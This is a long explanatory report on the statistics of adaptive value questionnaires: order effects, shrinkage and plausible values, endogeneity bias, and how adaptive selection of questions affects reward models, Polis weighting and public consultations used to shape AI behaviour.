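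The researchers compared randomly chosen questions with two adaptive methods. One method picks the comparison whose answer the current model predicts with the least confidence. The other, a Bayesian method, picks the comparison expected to reveal the most about the person's preferences. The Bayesian method usually did better, and the table compares it with random questions.

| Simulated person | Bayesian method compared with random questions |
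|---|---|
| Weights haven't changed yet | Better |
| Weights change once, five features | Often better again within 10 to 20 comparisons, but slower to recover after a late change |
| Weights change after 20 or 30 comparisons, ten features | Often about the same or worse |
| Follows if–then rules, few features | About the same or worse |
| Follows if–then rules, many features | Slightly better after 30 comparisons |
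| Uses features the program doesn't know about | Smaller advantage the more features are missing |
| Makes random errors in answering | Better, even when the errors are large |
| Weights vary randomly from question to question | About the same, unless the variation is small |

In the simulations with a single change, some people started caring only about their most important feature, some went from caring about one feature to caring about all of them, and others got completely new weights. The adaptive methods did worst when the weights were completely new. They had chosen their questions to refine weights that no longer applied, much like the persona program that settled too early on the wrong kind of person.

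These results don't show that a ten-question value test would do worse than random questions, because such a test would end before most of the simulated changes took place. Keswani and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people's values are more stable than the judgments they base on them. However, random questions are easy to beat, and Keswani and colleagues suggest that future studies also compare adaptive tests with questions that worked well with earlier respondents. The simulated changes also came at a set time, whatever the program had asked, so the simulations don't cover cases like Nina's and Paul's, in which the questions themselves cause the change.

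### What designers can do

One partial remedy is to begin with the same few questions for everyone, on different topics and in random order. The test then chooses the first adaptive question based on several answers instead of one, and nobody's path depends entirely on chance. This may reduce precision only slightly, since short adaptive tests gained little in the forced-choice trial by Lin and colleagues. But randomizing the order of the opening questions doesn't prevent order effects later in the test.

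Designers can measure those effects by giving some respondents the same questions in different, randomly chosen orders. Detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two orders with 80% probability takes about 16/d² people per order. That means about 87 people per order for an effect the size of the one in the multiple sclerosis case (0.43), and 400 for an effect of 0.2. A large survey can recruit that many people, but designers would have to repeat the test for every sequence they suspect of changing the answers.

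A less demanding check is to repeat an early question at the end. One person's changed answer means little, since people often change their answers by chance, but a shift in the same direction across hundreds of people would suggest an order effect. However, people may remember their first answer. Boerstler and colleagues could hide six repeated pairs among 60 comparisons, but a repeated question in a ten-item test would be obvious.

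*Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes asking people about kidney allocation repeatedly over time, so that the results reflect deeply held views instead of momentary ones. A value test could do this without extra questions by splitting ten items into two sessions of five. A passing mood would then affect only half the answers. The main drawback is that people drop out. Only 29 of the 82 people recruited for the larger kidney study answered every question in all ten sessions.

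A statistical model can also include position. For a yes/no item in position k, the simplest version is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b − δ(k − 1))))

where δ is how much the item's location changes with each later position. If δ is 0.05, people agree with the tenth question as if its location were 0.45 units higher. Kubinger and colleagues used a related model to study order in an adaptive intelligence test. Designers need calibration data in which position varies at random, because otherwise they can't separate δ from differences between the people who saw the item early and those who saw it late.

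This model can correct for a steady drift, such as people agreeing less as they tire, but not for the effect of one particular statement on answers to another. Even the small conservation bank has 182 ordered pairs of items, and estimating a separate effect for each pair would take far more data than most researchers have.

Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring some early answers or giving them less weight if people's preferences are still forming. That makes sense if people are learning as they answer, but if they are getting tired or repeating themselves to seem consistent, discounting early answers discards the best ones. In a ten-question test, dropping the first three also loses about 30% of the information.

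The most practical remedy may be to adapt less often. A test of five yes/no questions that adapts after every answer can produce up to 16 different sequences. If the program asks everyone the same two questions and then chooses one of three fixed sets, only three sequences are possible. Researchers can then randomly assign people to the sets during calibration and check whether the set someone gets shifts their answers to a few final questions that everyone gets.

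## Does adaptive questioning distort the picture of a population?

An adaptive test can measure individuals reasonably well and still give a wrong picture of the population. If the program shows a statement only to people likely to be torn about it, the percentage who agree is a poor estimate of agreement in the whole population. Scores from short tests also make people look more alike than they are, and make minorities look more like the majority. Statisticians know how to correct most of these errors, and international school tests already use the corrections. But the corrections need a complete record of questions and answers, and they can fail when the statistical model is wrong, which is a real worry with values.

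### Percentages that depend on who gets the question

Suppose half of a population is at θ = 1 on the tradition scale and the other half is at θ = −1. The statement "I follow my family's customs even when they are inconvenient" has a discrimination of 2 and a location of 1. Half of the more traditional group agrees with it and 2% of the other group does, so 26% of the population agrees. If the program showed the statement only to the more traditional group, 50% of the people who saw it would agree.

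A real program has to choose statements based on people's earlier answers. Suppose it starts with a statement located at 0, then shows the strong statement to those who agreed and a mild one, located at −1, to those who disagreed.

| Statement | Who gets it | Agreement among people who get it | Agreement if everyone got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (location 1) | People who agreed with the opening statement | 44% | 26% |
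| Mild (location −1) | People who disagreed with it | 56% | 74% |

Both rates move towards 50% because the program looks for questions that people are about equally likely to accept or reject. The two statements differ in actual popularity by 48 percentage points, but by only 12 in the raw results.

Raw rates can also hide change. If the traditional group grew from 50% to 70% of the population, true agreement with the strong statement would rise from 26% to 36%, but agreement among people who were shown the statement would rise only from 44% to 47%. Most of the change would appear in the number of people shown the statement, which a table of percentages usually leaves out.

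Researchers can correct the rates if the program makes some of its choices at random and records the probabilities. Suppose it shows the strong statement to everyone who agreed with the opening one and to a random 10% of those who disagreed. Out of 1,000 people, about 500 of the former and 50 of the latter would answer it, and about 221 and 4 would agree. Each of the 50 had a one-in-ten chance of getting the statement, so each counts ten times. The corrected rate is (221 + 10 × 4) / 1,000, or 26%. In general,

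corrected rate = Σ(y_i / p_i) / Σ(1 / p_i)

where y_i is 1 if person i agreed and 0 if not, and p_i is the probability that the program would show that person the statement.

This correction doesn't depend on any theory of how values produce answers, but it makes the estimate less precise. In the example, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 if all 1,000 people had answered. The correction also fails if some people had no chance of getting the statement. That is normal in an adaptive test, because the usual rules always pick the single best item, so designers have to build in the random choices before the test starts.

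### Why short tests make people look alike

Researchers who report scores instead of agreement rates face the shrinkage described earlier. At a reliability of .7, scores calculated as posterior means have only 70% of the true variance. In a normal distribution, 2.3% of people are more than two standard deviations above the average, but only about 0.8% of the scores would be. The scores would therefore understate the number of highly committed traditionalists by nearly two-thirds.

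Adaptive selection doesn't cause this shrinkage, since a fixed test with the same number of questions is usually less precise and shrinks the scores more. The problem arises when researchers use the adaptive method to shorten a test and then compare the results with those of a longer one. If a survey replaced a questionnaire with a reliability of .9 with an adaptive test with a reliability of .7, the share of scores above the same cutoff would fall from 1.8% to 0.8%, even if nobody's values had changed.

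Wu (2005), in *The Role of Plausible Values in Large-Scale Surveys*, simulated 2,000 students taking a fixed test and repeated the simulation 100 times. The true variance of their abilities was 1. The table compares the variance of three kinds of score.

| Test | Posterior means | Maximum likelihood | Plausible values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 questions | 0.78 | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| 20 questions, too easy for the group | 0.68 | 1.66 | 1.00 |
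| 3 questions | 0.36 | 2.35 | 1.00 |

Maximum likelihood makes the population look more varied than it is, because the random errors in the scores add to the real differences between people. Testing more students doesn't reduce either bias. Asking each student more questions does, but the test is meant to be short.

Plausible values are random draws from each person's posterior distribution. The respondent in the five-question tradition test had an estimate of 0.77 and a standard error of 0.46. A researcher might store five draws for that person, such as 0.31, 0.58, 0.85, 1.02 and 1.37, instead of only the 0.77. Across the population, the draws restore the variance that shrinkage removed. At a reliability of .7, the posterior means have a variance of 0.7, and the uncertainty around each one adds 0.3, for a total of 1. The share of draws above two standard deviations is then 2.3%, which matches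 the true share in the population.

Jewsbury, Jia and Gonzalez (2024), in *Considerations for the use of plausible values in large-scale assessments*, explain how to use the draws. The researcher calculates the figure of interest, such as the share of committed traditionalists, separately for each set of draws, and then averages the results. Averaging each person's draws first would bring back most of the shrinkage. With five draws per person, the averages would have a variance of 0.76. The squared standard error of the final figure is

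SE² = W + (1 + 1/M) · B

where M is the number of sets, W is the average sampling variance within a set, and B is the variance of the results between sets. B grows when the test is short, so the published margin of error includes the uncertainty about individuals.

The draws are unsuitable as personal results because two people who gave identical answers would get different scores. A value test used for both personal results and population research should therefore give the respondent a posterior mean and the researcher a set of draws.

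Plausible values can't add information that the answers lack. In the earlier example of a test with five questions about tradition and none about conformity, the estimate for conformity was always 0.6 times the estimate for tradition, so the two scores would correlate perfectly across the population. Plausible values would correlate at 0.6, which looks more reasonable but is just the correlation that the designer assumed. A researcher who wants to know whether tradition and conformity are correlated has to ask about both.

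### How a minority drifts towards the majority

The usual prior assumes that everyone comes from the same population. Suppose a small religious minority has an average of 1.0 on the tradition scale, while the prior is centred on 0. The minority's average score will then be about

r × group average + (1 − r) × prior average

where r is the reliability. At .7 that is 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0, or 0.7. With one portrait per value and a reliability of about .41, the group would appear at 0.41, less than half its true distance from everyone else. The group could have a million members in the sample and the result would be the same.

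A prior based on the wrong people can shift the estimated average of a whole country in the same way. If the program for the conservation bank had started everyone at zero instead of the polling sample's average of 0.48, a test with a reliability of .7 would have estimated the public's average at 0.34.

Drawing plausible values doesn't fix this by itself, because draws based on the common prior also average 0.7 for the minority. The researcher has to include group membership in the model, so that each group gets a prior centred on its own average. The program estimates these averages from the answers.

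According to Wu, including group membership in the model does not make it circular to then find a difference between groups, because if the groups have the same average, the estimated difference will not be significantly different from zero. Leaving group membership out is the stronger assumption, because it pulls any estimated difference towards zero.

The researcher has to choose the groups before drawing the values. If the model leaves out diet, anyone who later uses the draws to compare vegetarians with meat-eaters will probably underestimate the difference. School testing programmes therefore include many background variables in their models. Jewsbury and colleagues describe how the programmes first condense these variables into a smaller set that usually keeps 80 to 90% of the variation.

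Averages for small groups are still imprecise. If people within a group have a standard deviation of 1 and the test has a reliability of .7, 200 members are enough to estimate the group's average with a standard error of 0.08. With 20 members the standard error is 0.27, so a designer may prefer to base the estimate partly on data from the wider population. Group-specific priors are also hard to defend for personal results because, like the group-specific item locations discussed earlier, they could give two people different scores for identical answers.

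Researchers can't give each group its own prior if they don't know who belongs to which group. Suppose a country consists of two equal camps, at θ = 1 and θ = −1, with no one in between, and the researchers use a single normal prior for everyone. If the test has a reliability of .7 and normally distributed errors, about 34% of the plausible values will lie between −0.5 and 0.5, where there are no people. The average and variance will be right, but a graph of the plausible values will have a single hump in the middle. At a reliability of .9, the share between −0.5 and 0.5 falls to 18%.

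*Plausible Values in Dexter*, a guide to an R package for analyzing tests, simulates a similar two-humped population with 10, 20 and 50 questions. The draws reproduce the true shape if there are enough questions, but a wrong prior increases the number required. *What can we learn from Plausible Values?* (2016) proves that the distribution of the draws approaches the true one as the number of questions grows. A ten-question value test is far from that limit, so researchers shouldn't use one with a normal prior to decide whether a society is polarized.

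### When early errors choose the later questions

In the cases so far, the program's choices have depended on people's real positions, or on answers that roughly reflect them. The choices also depend on random errors in those answers, and this dependence can bias the results even if everyone in the population is the same.

The best-studied case comes from conjoint analysis, a market research method that estimates how much weight buyers give each feature of a product from their reactions to whole products. In a popular adaptive version, people see two products and rate how much they prefer one to the other. The program picks pairs with nearly equal predicted appeal. Hauser and Toubia (2005) showed in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* that this rule makes the estimated weights too large.

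The flood plans from earlier illustrate why. Suppose protecting the homes is worth 30 points to a resident and preserving the historic centre 20. The program asks how much more she cares about the homes. The true answer is 10, but her answers contain random errors with a standard deviation of 20.

If she gives a positive number, the centre looks less important, so the program next asks what the centre is worth on its own. It then adds her two answers to get the weight for the homes. Because it does this only when her first answer is above zero, it leaves out cases where a large error pushed that answer below zero. The remaining errors are positive on average, so the homes get too much weight.

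If she gives a negative number, the program asks about the homes instead and calculates the centre's weight from the difference. That weight then comes out too high for the same reason. Averaged over many such residents, the estimates are about 37 and 27 instead of 30 and 20. Both are about 7 points too high, which is 23% of the larger weight and 35% of the smaller one.

Hauser and Toubia call this a winner's curse, because the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. A program that searches a long list for the pair closest to a tie tends to find one that looks closer than it is. The respondent's answer is then larger than predicted, and the program raises its estimates.

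They simulated 1,000 people with identical preferences about laptop bags, each of whom answered 20 adaptive questions.

| Feature | True weight | Average estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle | 10 | 11.8 | +18% |
| Lower price | 20 | 23.6 | +18% |
| Mesh pocket | 50 | 55.4 | +11% |
| Size | 90 | 100.5 | +12% |

The estimates for all ten features were 11 to 18% too high, with the largest percentage errors for the smallest weights. When the researchers kept the same questions but drew new random errors for the answers, the bias disappeared. This is good evidence that the link between early errors and later questions caused the bias.

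Inflating every weight equally would do little harm because it wouldn't change anyone's priorities. But after rescaling to remove the general inflation, the smallest weights were still about 6% too high, while the others were nearly right. In a value profile, this would make minor concerns look slightly more important than they are. The effect on trade-offs can be larger. Because the simulation's estimates of how much people cared about price were too high, the best feature appeared to be worth $142 instead of $150. A company that could add the feature for $145 would have wrongly left it out.

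Evidence from real buyers is weaker. In a field comparison, 80 people answered adaptive questions about laptop bags and 88 others answered fixed ones. The adaptive weights were 42% higher on average, but the difference varied widely by feature. The weight for size was about five times as high in the adaptive group, while the weight for a pocket for an electronic organizer was negative. Hauser and Toubia call the comparison "only suggestive" because the two groups may have had different preferences. The gap is also much larger than the simulated one, so it probably has other causes too. For instance, the adaptive questions produced 16% more response error.

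Adaptive tests that ask which option is better, rather than by how much, may avoid most of the problem. Hauser and Toubia tested one such method, which uses cutting planes, and found no significant difference in bias between its questions and fixed ones. However, *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts* (Danaf, Guevara and colleagues, 2020) cites later work in which developers of cutting-plane methods found them susceptible to bias, though less so as people answered more questions.

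### Why keeping every answer helps

The resident's weights came out wrong because the program solved for each person separately and the researcher then averaged the results. If 1,000 residents all have weights of 30 and 20, and the researcher fits a single pair of weights to all 2,000 answers, the estimates will be close to 30 and 20. The error in each answer is still random when the program asks the question, and the joint analysis treats every sequence of questions the same way, whether its errors were lucky or unlucky.

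Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, make a general version of this argument. They appeal to the likelihood principle, which holds that everything the data can tell about a model's parameters is in the likelihood, the probability of the data as a function of those parameters. For two questions, x₁ and x₂, with answers y₁ and y₂, the probability of the whole session is

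Q(x₁) · P(y₁ | x₁, θ) · Q(x₂ | x₁, y₁) · P(y₂ | x₂, θ)

The Q terms are the probabilities that the program picks each question. They depend only on the earlier questions and answers, which the researcher has on file, so they are the same for every value of θ. Multiplying the likelihood by a constant doesn't change which θ fits best, so the researcher can drop the Q terms and analyze the answers as if the questions had been fixed in advance.

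This means that, with a correct model and enough people, the estimates for the population approach the truth, though individual estimates may still be biased after two questions. Jewsbury and colleagues apply similar reasoning to adaptive school tests, treating the questions a student never saw as missing data that the analysis can ignore.

The argument fails if the researcher discards answers that the program used. If someone from the two-camp population agreed with the opening statement and then rejected the strong one, there is a 79% chance that this person belongs to the traditional camp. The chance falls to 34% if the researcher deletes the opening answer and uses only the rejection, because the remaining record doesn't show that the program gave the strong statement only to people who had sounded traditional.

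Without y₁, the correct likelihood has to add up all the opening answers that could have led to the second question:

Σ P(y₁ | x₁, θ) · Q(x₂ | x₁, y₁), summed over y₁

This sum depends on θ, so the researcher can't drop it. Danaf and colleagues use this reasoning to explain some of the disagreement. The simulated buyers rated each feature directly before comparing any bags, and the program used the ratings to choose its questions. The paper's *Technical Appendix* confirms that the main simulation left those ratings out of the final estimates.

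The missing ratings matter more when people differ. In another simulation, Hauser and Toubia gave each person different weights and fitted one set of weights to everyone's answers, and the estimates were 41% too low. A program that looks for near-ties asks people mostly about things they care little about, so the direct evidence about each feature comes from the people who value it least. If two weights vary independently and evenly between 10 and 30, and the program always asks about the smaller one, the answers average 16.7 instead of 20. Hauser and Toubia found that shrinking individual estimates towards the population average didn't correct the error, because that average was also too low.

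According to Danaf and colleagues, population estimates are sound if the opening questions don't depend on unrecorded information about the person, and the analysis includes every later question and answer and allows for differences between people. These conditions are easy to break by accident. A researcher might discard warm-up questions, delete an item that performed badly, or follow the suggestion from the kidney research to ignore early answers while preferences are forming. If a program chose the opening question from someone's age or chat history, the analysis needs that information too, but the company may have deleted it for privacy. Danaf, Guevara and Ben-Akiva, in *A control-function correction for endogeneity in random coefficients models*, propose a correction for cases where keeping the full history isn't feasible.

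### When the model is wrong

Even a complete record gives a distorted picture if researchers misinterpret the answers. Suppose 30% of people care strongly about religion and 30% care strongly about their nation, and the two are unrelated. Then 21% care about the nation but not religion. A test that treats conservation as a single trait opens with a religious statement. When these people reject it, the program moves on to milder religious statements and gives them the same low scores as the 49% who care about neither.

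The result will be wrong even if the researcher keeps every answer, uses the full likelihood and draws plausible values. None of the answers contradicts the model, because the program never asked these people about their nation. A fixed test with questions on both subjects would also give a muddled score, but its data would show that answers on the two subjects were unrelated.

The most direct safeguard is to ask everyone a random question or two, as suggested earlier for persona models. A one-trait model would predict that few people who rejected the religious statement feel strongly about their nation, but the random questions would show that 30% do. This check requires a large sample. If 1,000 people each answer one random question from a bank of 14, each question gets about 71 answers, and its agreement rate has a margin of error of up to 12 percentage points. With 10,000 people, the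 margin falls to about 4 points.

PISA, the OECD's international survey of 15-year-olds' skills, uses a larger safeguard by not always matching questions to students' earlier answers. It reports results for countries and groups, not for individual students, and has used adaptive tests for reading since 2018 and for mathematics since 2022. In simulations for *Introduction of multistage adaptive testing design in PISA 2018*, the adaptive reading test improved precision by 4 to 5%, and by up to 10% for the weakest and strongest students. According to the OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023), a random 25% of students got a non-adaptive mathematics test. In reading, PISA deliberately gave some students a different set of questions than their answers called for. Both steps ensured that every question got answers from students with a wide range of abilities.

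A value survey could do the same, giving 1,000 of its 4,000 respondents a fixed questionnaire and the other 3,000 an adaptive test. If both had a reliability of .7, researchers using scores corrected for shrinkage would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.12 standard deviations between the two groups' averages. They should also compare the spread of the scores and the averages of known minorities, since an adaptive test can get the overall average right while giving inaccurate scores to the people furthest from it.

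## What happens when the answers are used to train AI systems?

Companies bring people's values into AI models by asking people to compare chatbot answers, holding public consultations on how AI should behave, or fitting a model to one user's profile. Adaptive questioning so far plays only a small part in these methods. The choice of questions can change what a model learns even if everyone answers accurately. But researchers have mostly tested adaptive methods with AI judges or simulated users, so their effect on different groups of people is largely unknown.

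| Route | How developers pick questions today | What researchers have measured about adaptive choice |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of AI answers | Common open datasets use fixed rules; adaptive selection is experimental | Quality of the trained model, with AI judges in place of people |
| Anthropic's public consultation | An online platform that weights statements by other participants' votes | Nothing about how the weighting changed the result |
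| OpenAI's public consultation | Prompts picked in advance | Nothing, because the questions didn't adapt |
| Personal profiles | Adaptive in research prototypes | Accuracy in small trials and with simulated users |

### One score for everyone

A reward model is a program that scores chatbot answers. Developers fit it to people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, use in this form:

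P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. With a two-point lead, this rises to 88%.

The yes/no model for adaptive tests uses the same curve, but a value test estimates a θ for each person, while the usual reward model has no parameter for the person. If 70% of the choices favour A, the scores are the same whether 70% of people always prefer A or everyone prefers A 70% of the time. Training then pushes the chatbot towards the higher-scoring answer for all users. Blair and colleagues warn that this can suppress minority preferences.

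### Which disagreements the program looks for

Developers can reduce labelling by asking people to compare the answers for which the reward model's prediction is least certain. Suppose 90% of people prefer a secular answer to a question about family duties, and the other 10%, all religious, prefer an answer that appeals to tradition. On another question, people split evenly. This method selects the second question because the result of the first is easier to predict. It therefore collects more data on disagreements between large groups than on a small group's disagreement with everyone else.

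Other methods train several versions of the reward model and ask people about comparisons for which the versions' predictions differ, usually because the training data included few similar examples. This could direct questions to neglected topics. It still wouldn't reveal a minority with firm views on a topic the data already covers well, because all the versions would predict the same 90%.

The choice of pairs also affects what kind of average the reward model learns. Suppose 60% of people mildly prefer gentle answers to blunt ones, and 40% strongly prefer blunt ones. Each extra unit of gentleness is worth 0.5 points to the first group and −2 points to the second. The table shows how often people would choose the gentler answer under the Bradley–Terry formula.

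| Difference in gentleness | Mild preference for gentle | Strong preference for blunt | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (0.25 units) | 53% | 38% | 47% |
| Large (4 units) | 88% | Under 1% | 53% |

A reward model trained on the similar pairs would learn that blunt answers are better, and one trained on the contrasting pairs would learn that gentle ones are better. When the answers are similar, people with strong preferences have more influence, because the others choose almost at random. When the answers are very different, nearly everyone follows their preference, so the result is close to a majority vote. A program that selects near-ties therefore produces a different average from one that selects clear contrasts.

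These numbers are invented, and no experiment described here tests the effect on real people. But the example shows why a developer can't call the result "what people prefer" without saying how the program picked the pairs.

### What active selection has achieved

Melikidze and colleagues compared nine ways of picking two answers from a pool written by 30 language models. Another language model then judged each pair on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well they followed instructions. The researchers used the results to train a chatbot and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1.

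| Rule for picking the two answers | Chatbot, average of four tests | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two answers that both seem good | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| A large model's answer and a small model's answer, every time | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Picking the most uncertain comparisons produced a worse chatbot than picking at random. It produced a better reward model, but the improvement was just under the 0.02 that the researchers treat as meaningful. Picking comparisons with large gaps worked much better. A chatbot trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of these comparisons did better than one trained on 60,000 random ones. The reward model needed about 40,000 to match one trained on a full set collected without active selection.

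The last row shows again that a good fixed rule can be hard to outperform. The rule in that row produced the best chatbot without any adaptation, although its reward model was poor.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from active selection. The selection program picked the prompts on which a chatbot's answers were least predictable, then the pairs of answers with the largest gap in estimated quality. Chatbots trained on these pairs did no better than those trained on random pairs, and each round took about 20 times as long. Active selection did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B, which sometimes lost much of its general ability when trained on random pairs.

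The two studies' results may differ because of where the answers came from. Melikidze and colleagues used answers from models ranging from weak to strong, so a program could find large gaps between answers. Oh and colleagues used a single model's own answers, which were probably more alike. Both studies trained models with at most eight billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Researchers are still developing the method. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proposes another uncertainty rule and tests it on existing preference datasets.

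Neither experiment could measure the effect on subgroups, because AI judges provided the labels. Large gaps in quality are also easier to define for mathematics or instruction-following than for contested values, where groups may disagree about which answers are good.

A program could also choose whom to ask. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes proposals to choose the comparison and the annotator together, including methods that seek annotators with useful expertise. This could bring in people whose views the model predicts badly. But if the program chose annotators whose answers matched its existing estimates, it would make the minority problem worse.

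### Statements weighted by other people's votes

Public consultations can collect values more directly. Polis is an open-source platform on which people write short statements about a topic and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. It shows each person one statement at a time, drawn at random from those they haven't voted on, with weights based on everyone's votes. Unlike the adaptive tests described so far, it doesn't use a person's own answers to estimate which question would suit them best.

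Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, gives the formula from the platform's source code:

weight = [a · (1 − p) · (1 + E) · (1 + 8 · 2^(−S/5))]²

S is the number of votes on the statement. The terms a and p are the shares of "agree" and "pass" votes, each adjusted by adding 1 to the count and 2 to the total. E measures how well the statement separates participants on a map of their opinions. The last term gives new statements more weight, starting at 9 and falling to 3 after ten votes.

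The formula gives much more weight to statements that people agree with. For a statement that ten people have all agreed with, a is 11/12, and for one that ten people have all disagreed with, it is 1/12. If E is the same for both, the first statement's weight is 121 times the second's. A statement that matters to a minority could therefore do badly with its first ten voters and rarely reach the people who would support it.

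Passing on a comment also lowers its weight. *Comment Routing*, by The Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, acknowledges a debate about whether people also pass on expert opinions because the language is technical.

Gelauff analysed 119 Polis conversations and found that 82% of statements with at least ten votes from people other than the author drew more agreement than disagreement. Polis's weighting of which statements to show may have contributed to this, but participants may also write statements that most people agree with. From March 2025 to July 2026, a software error gave every statement the same chance of being shown, so Polis's questions weren't adaptive. Researchers could compare conversations from that period with others to help separate the two explanations.

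Polis also has many missing votes. The median conversation had 128 statements but only about 33 votes per participant. To sort people into opinion groups, the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement, then adjusts the positions of people who voted on few statements. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) admit in *Polis* that the weighting violates the assumptions behind this adjustment.

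The sampling weights described in the previous section could correct the agreement rates. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Semi Randomly*, every accepted statement has some chance of being shown to any participant. Gelauff also reconstructed the intended weights from exported data. The correction would be least precise for statements that the formula gives low weights, since few people vote on them.

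### Surveys that favour promising statements

*Crowdsourced Adaptive Surveys* (Velez, 2024) used a similar idea in ordinary questionnaires. Respondents write a claim or an issue, and a language model turns it into a rating question for later respondents. A bandit algorithm then chooses which questions to ask, balancing those that have performed well against those that have less data.

For each question, the program keeps an estimate of the average rating and its uncertainty. It draws a random value from each estimate's distribution and favours the questions with the highest draws. A question with few ratings has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets a high draw and another chance of being selected. Velez also gave every question at least a 1% probability of being selected and used the selection probabilities to correct the averages.

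In one study, 820 Americans each rated the importance of an issue they had named themselves and eight others. The survey began with popular issues from Gallup polls, but some of the highest ratings went to issues that respondents had added, such as healthcare affordability and the cost of living, which a fixed list based on the Gallup issues would have missed.

The method finds issues that many people rate highly, which isn't the same as measuring a population's values. Suppose 5% of people consider disability access extremely important and rate it 5 out of 5, while everyone else rates it 2. Its average rating is 2.15, so respondents will rarely see it. Issues suggested late also get fewer ratings. Velez considers the method less suitable when researchers have validated questions or need to repeat the same questions over time.

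### What Anthropic asked

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a consultation by the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. The two organisations recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, after screening out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used a modified version of Polis that required them to vote on 30 statements before adding their own.

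The organisers started with 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing principles. Participants submitted 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. After moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and ideas they thought were impossible to implement through training, 275 statements remained. The average participant had voted on at most about one in seven of them.

Polis sorted participants into two groups. The researchers then multiplied each statement's estimated agreement rate in one group by its rate in the other, and kept the statements with the highest products. They stopped at 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own principles, and this put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72 and just miss the cut-off.

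This rule protects each group from being outvoted by the other, but it removes the issues on which the groups disagree. It can also exclude statements that few people have seen. Polis's formula adjusts agreement rates towards 50%, so a statement with only four votes in each group would score 0.69 even if all eight people agreed with it.

Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's principles and compared it with a model trained in the same way on Anthropic's own principles. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories tested and was about as good as the other at language and mathematics. However, its answers to political questions were two to three percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think it declined to give opinions more often because the public had asked for impartiality.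 A model can therefore follow principles that people agree on without giving the answers those people would give.

### What OpenAI asked

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English. Participants ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. Researchers picked the prompts in advance to cover disputed parts of the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave, and didn't adapt them to participants' earlier answers.

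A language model then used the Model Spec to rank the same answers, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in areas such as political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. Researchers and language models turned these disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI adopted some after an internal review. It didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. The adopted changes therefore reflect the company's interpretation of participants' rankings rather than a measurement of their values.

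In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released a dataset from the same consultation. For each prompt, participants rated six criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10, and could add and rate their own. The full dataset contains about 15,000 criteria, including contradictory ones. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt. The researchers warn that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

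In this study, unlike in Polis, people didn't see each other's suggestions, so each suggestion was rated only by the person who wrote it. The scoring rule for the full version multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of raters. Under this rule, a suggestion that its writer rates 10 counts as much as a criterion that 16 people rate 5 on average.

### Profiles for one person

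Personalisation avoids the need for a single average and, of the three routes, most resembles a value test. The two adaptive systems described earlier, by Blair and colleagues and by Bose and colleagues, are still research prototypes.

Blair and colleagues point out that individual profiles could also guide decisions for a group. A developer could combine them by an explicit rule, such as choosing the policy that is best for the least satisfied person, instead of leaving the trade-off to a single reward model. This would make the choice visible, but the person who appears worst off might be the one whose profile contains the largest error.

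### When errors cancel

Random errors in individual scores matter little if a developer only needs an average. If each person's score has an independent error of 0.6, the average for 1,000 people has a measurement error of about 0.02. Hitzig and colleagues found a related effect in a follow-up with 982 people. The answer that scored better on the criteria won just over 60% of individual comparisons, but the scores matched about 75% of the comparisons in the crowd's combined ranking. Averaging removes real disagreements between people as well as their errors, so the higher figure doesn't mean the scores describe each person better.

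Errors that everyone shares, such as those from a misleading prompt, don't cancel out. Choosing which statements to show based on other people's votes can also cause a lasting error if early voters push a statement out of view before its supporters arrive.

Even independent errors can change which statements a developer keeps when it applies a cut-off. Suppose 90% of each group supports a statement, but people press the wrong button 10% of the time. Recorded support is then 82% in each group, and the product of the two groups' support falls from 0.81 to 0.67, below Anthropic's cut-off. Anthropic set the cut-off to keep a certain number of ideas, so errors that affected every statement equally would have lowered the cut-off too. But if people misread complicated statements more often, those statements would be more likely to drop out, however many people voted.

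Errors in a personal profile can't be averaged out across people. If a user's profile wrongly records that they don't care about tradition, they get advice based on that error every time.

### The case for adapting and the case against

The strongest theoretical argument for adaptive questions comes from research on large consultations. In *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2023) studied how to pick a short list of statements that represents everyone. If the list has ten places, then in any group of a tenth of the participants who all support the same statement, at least one person should support something on the list.

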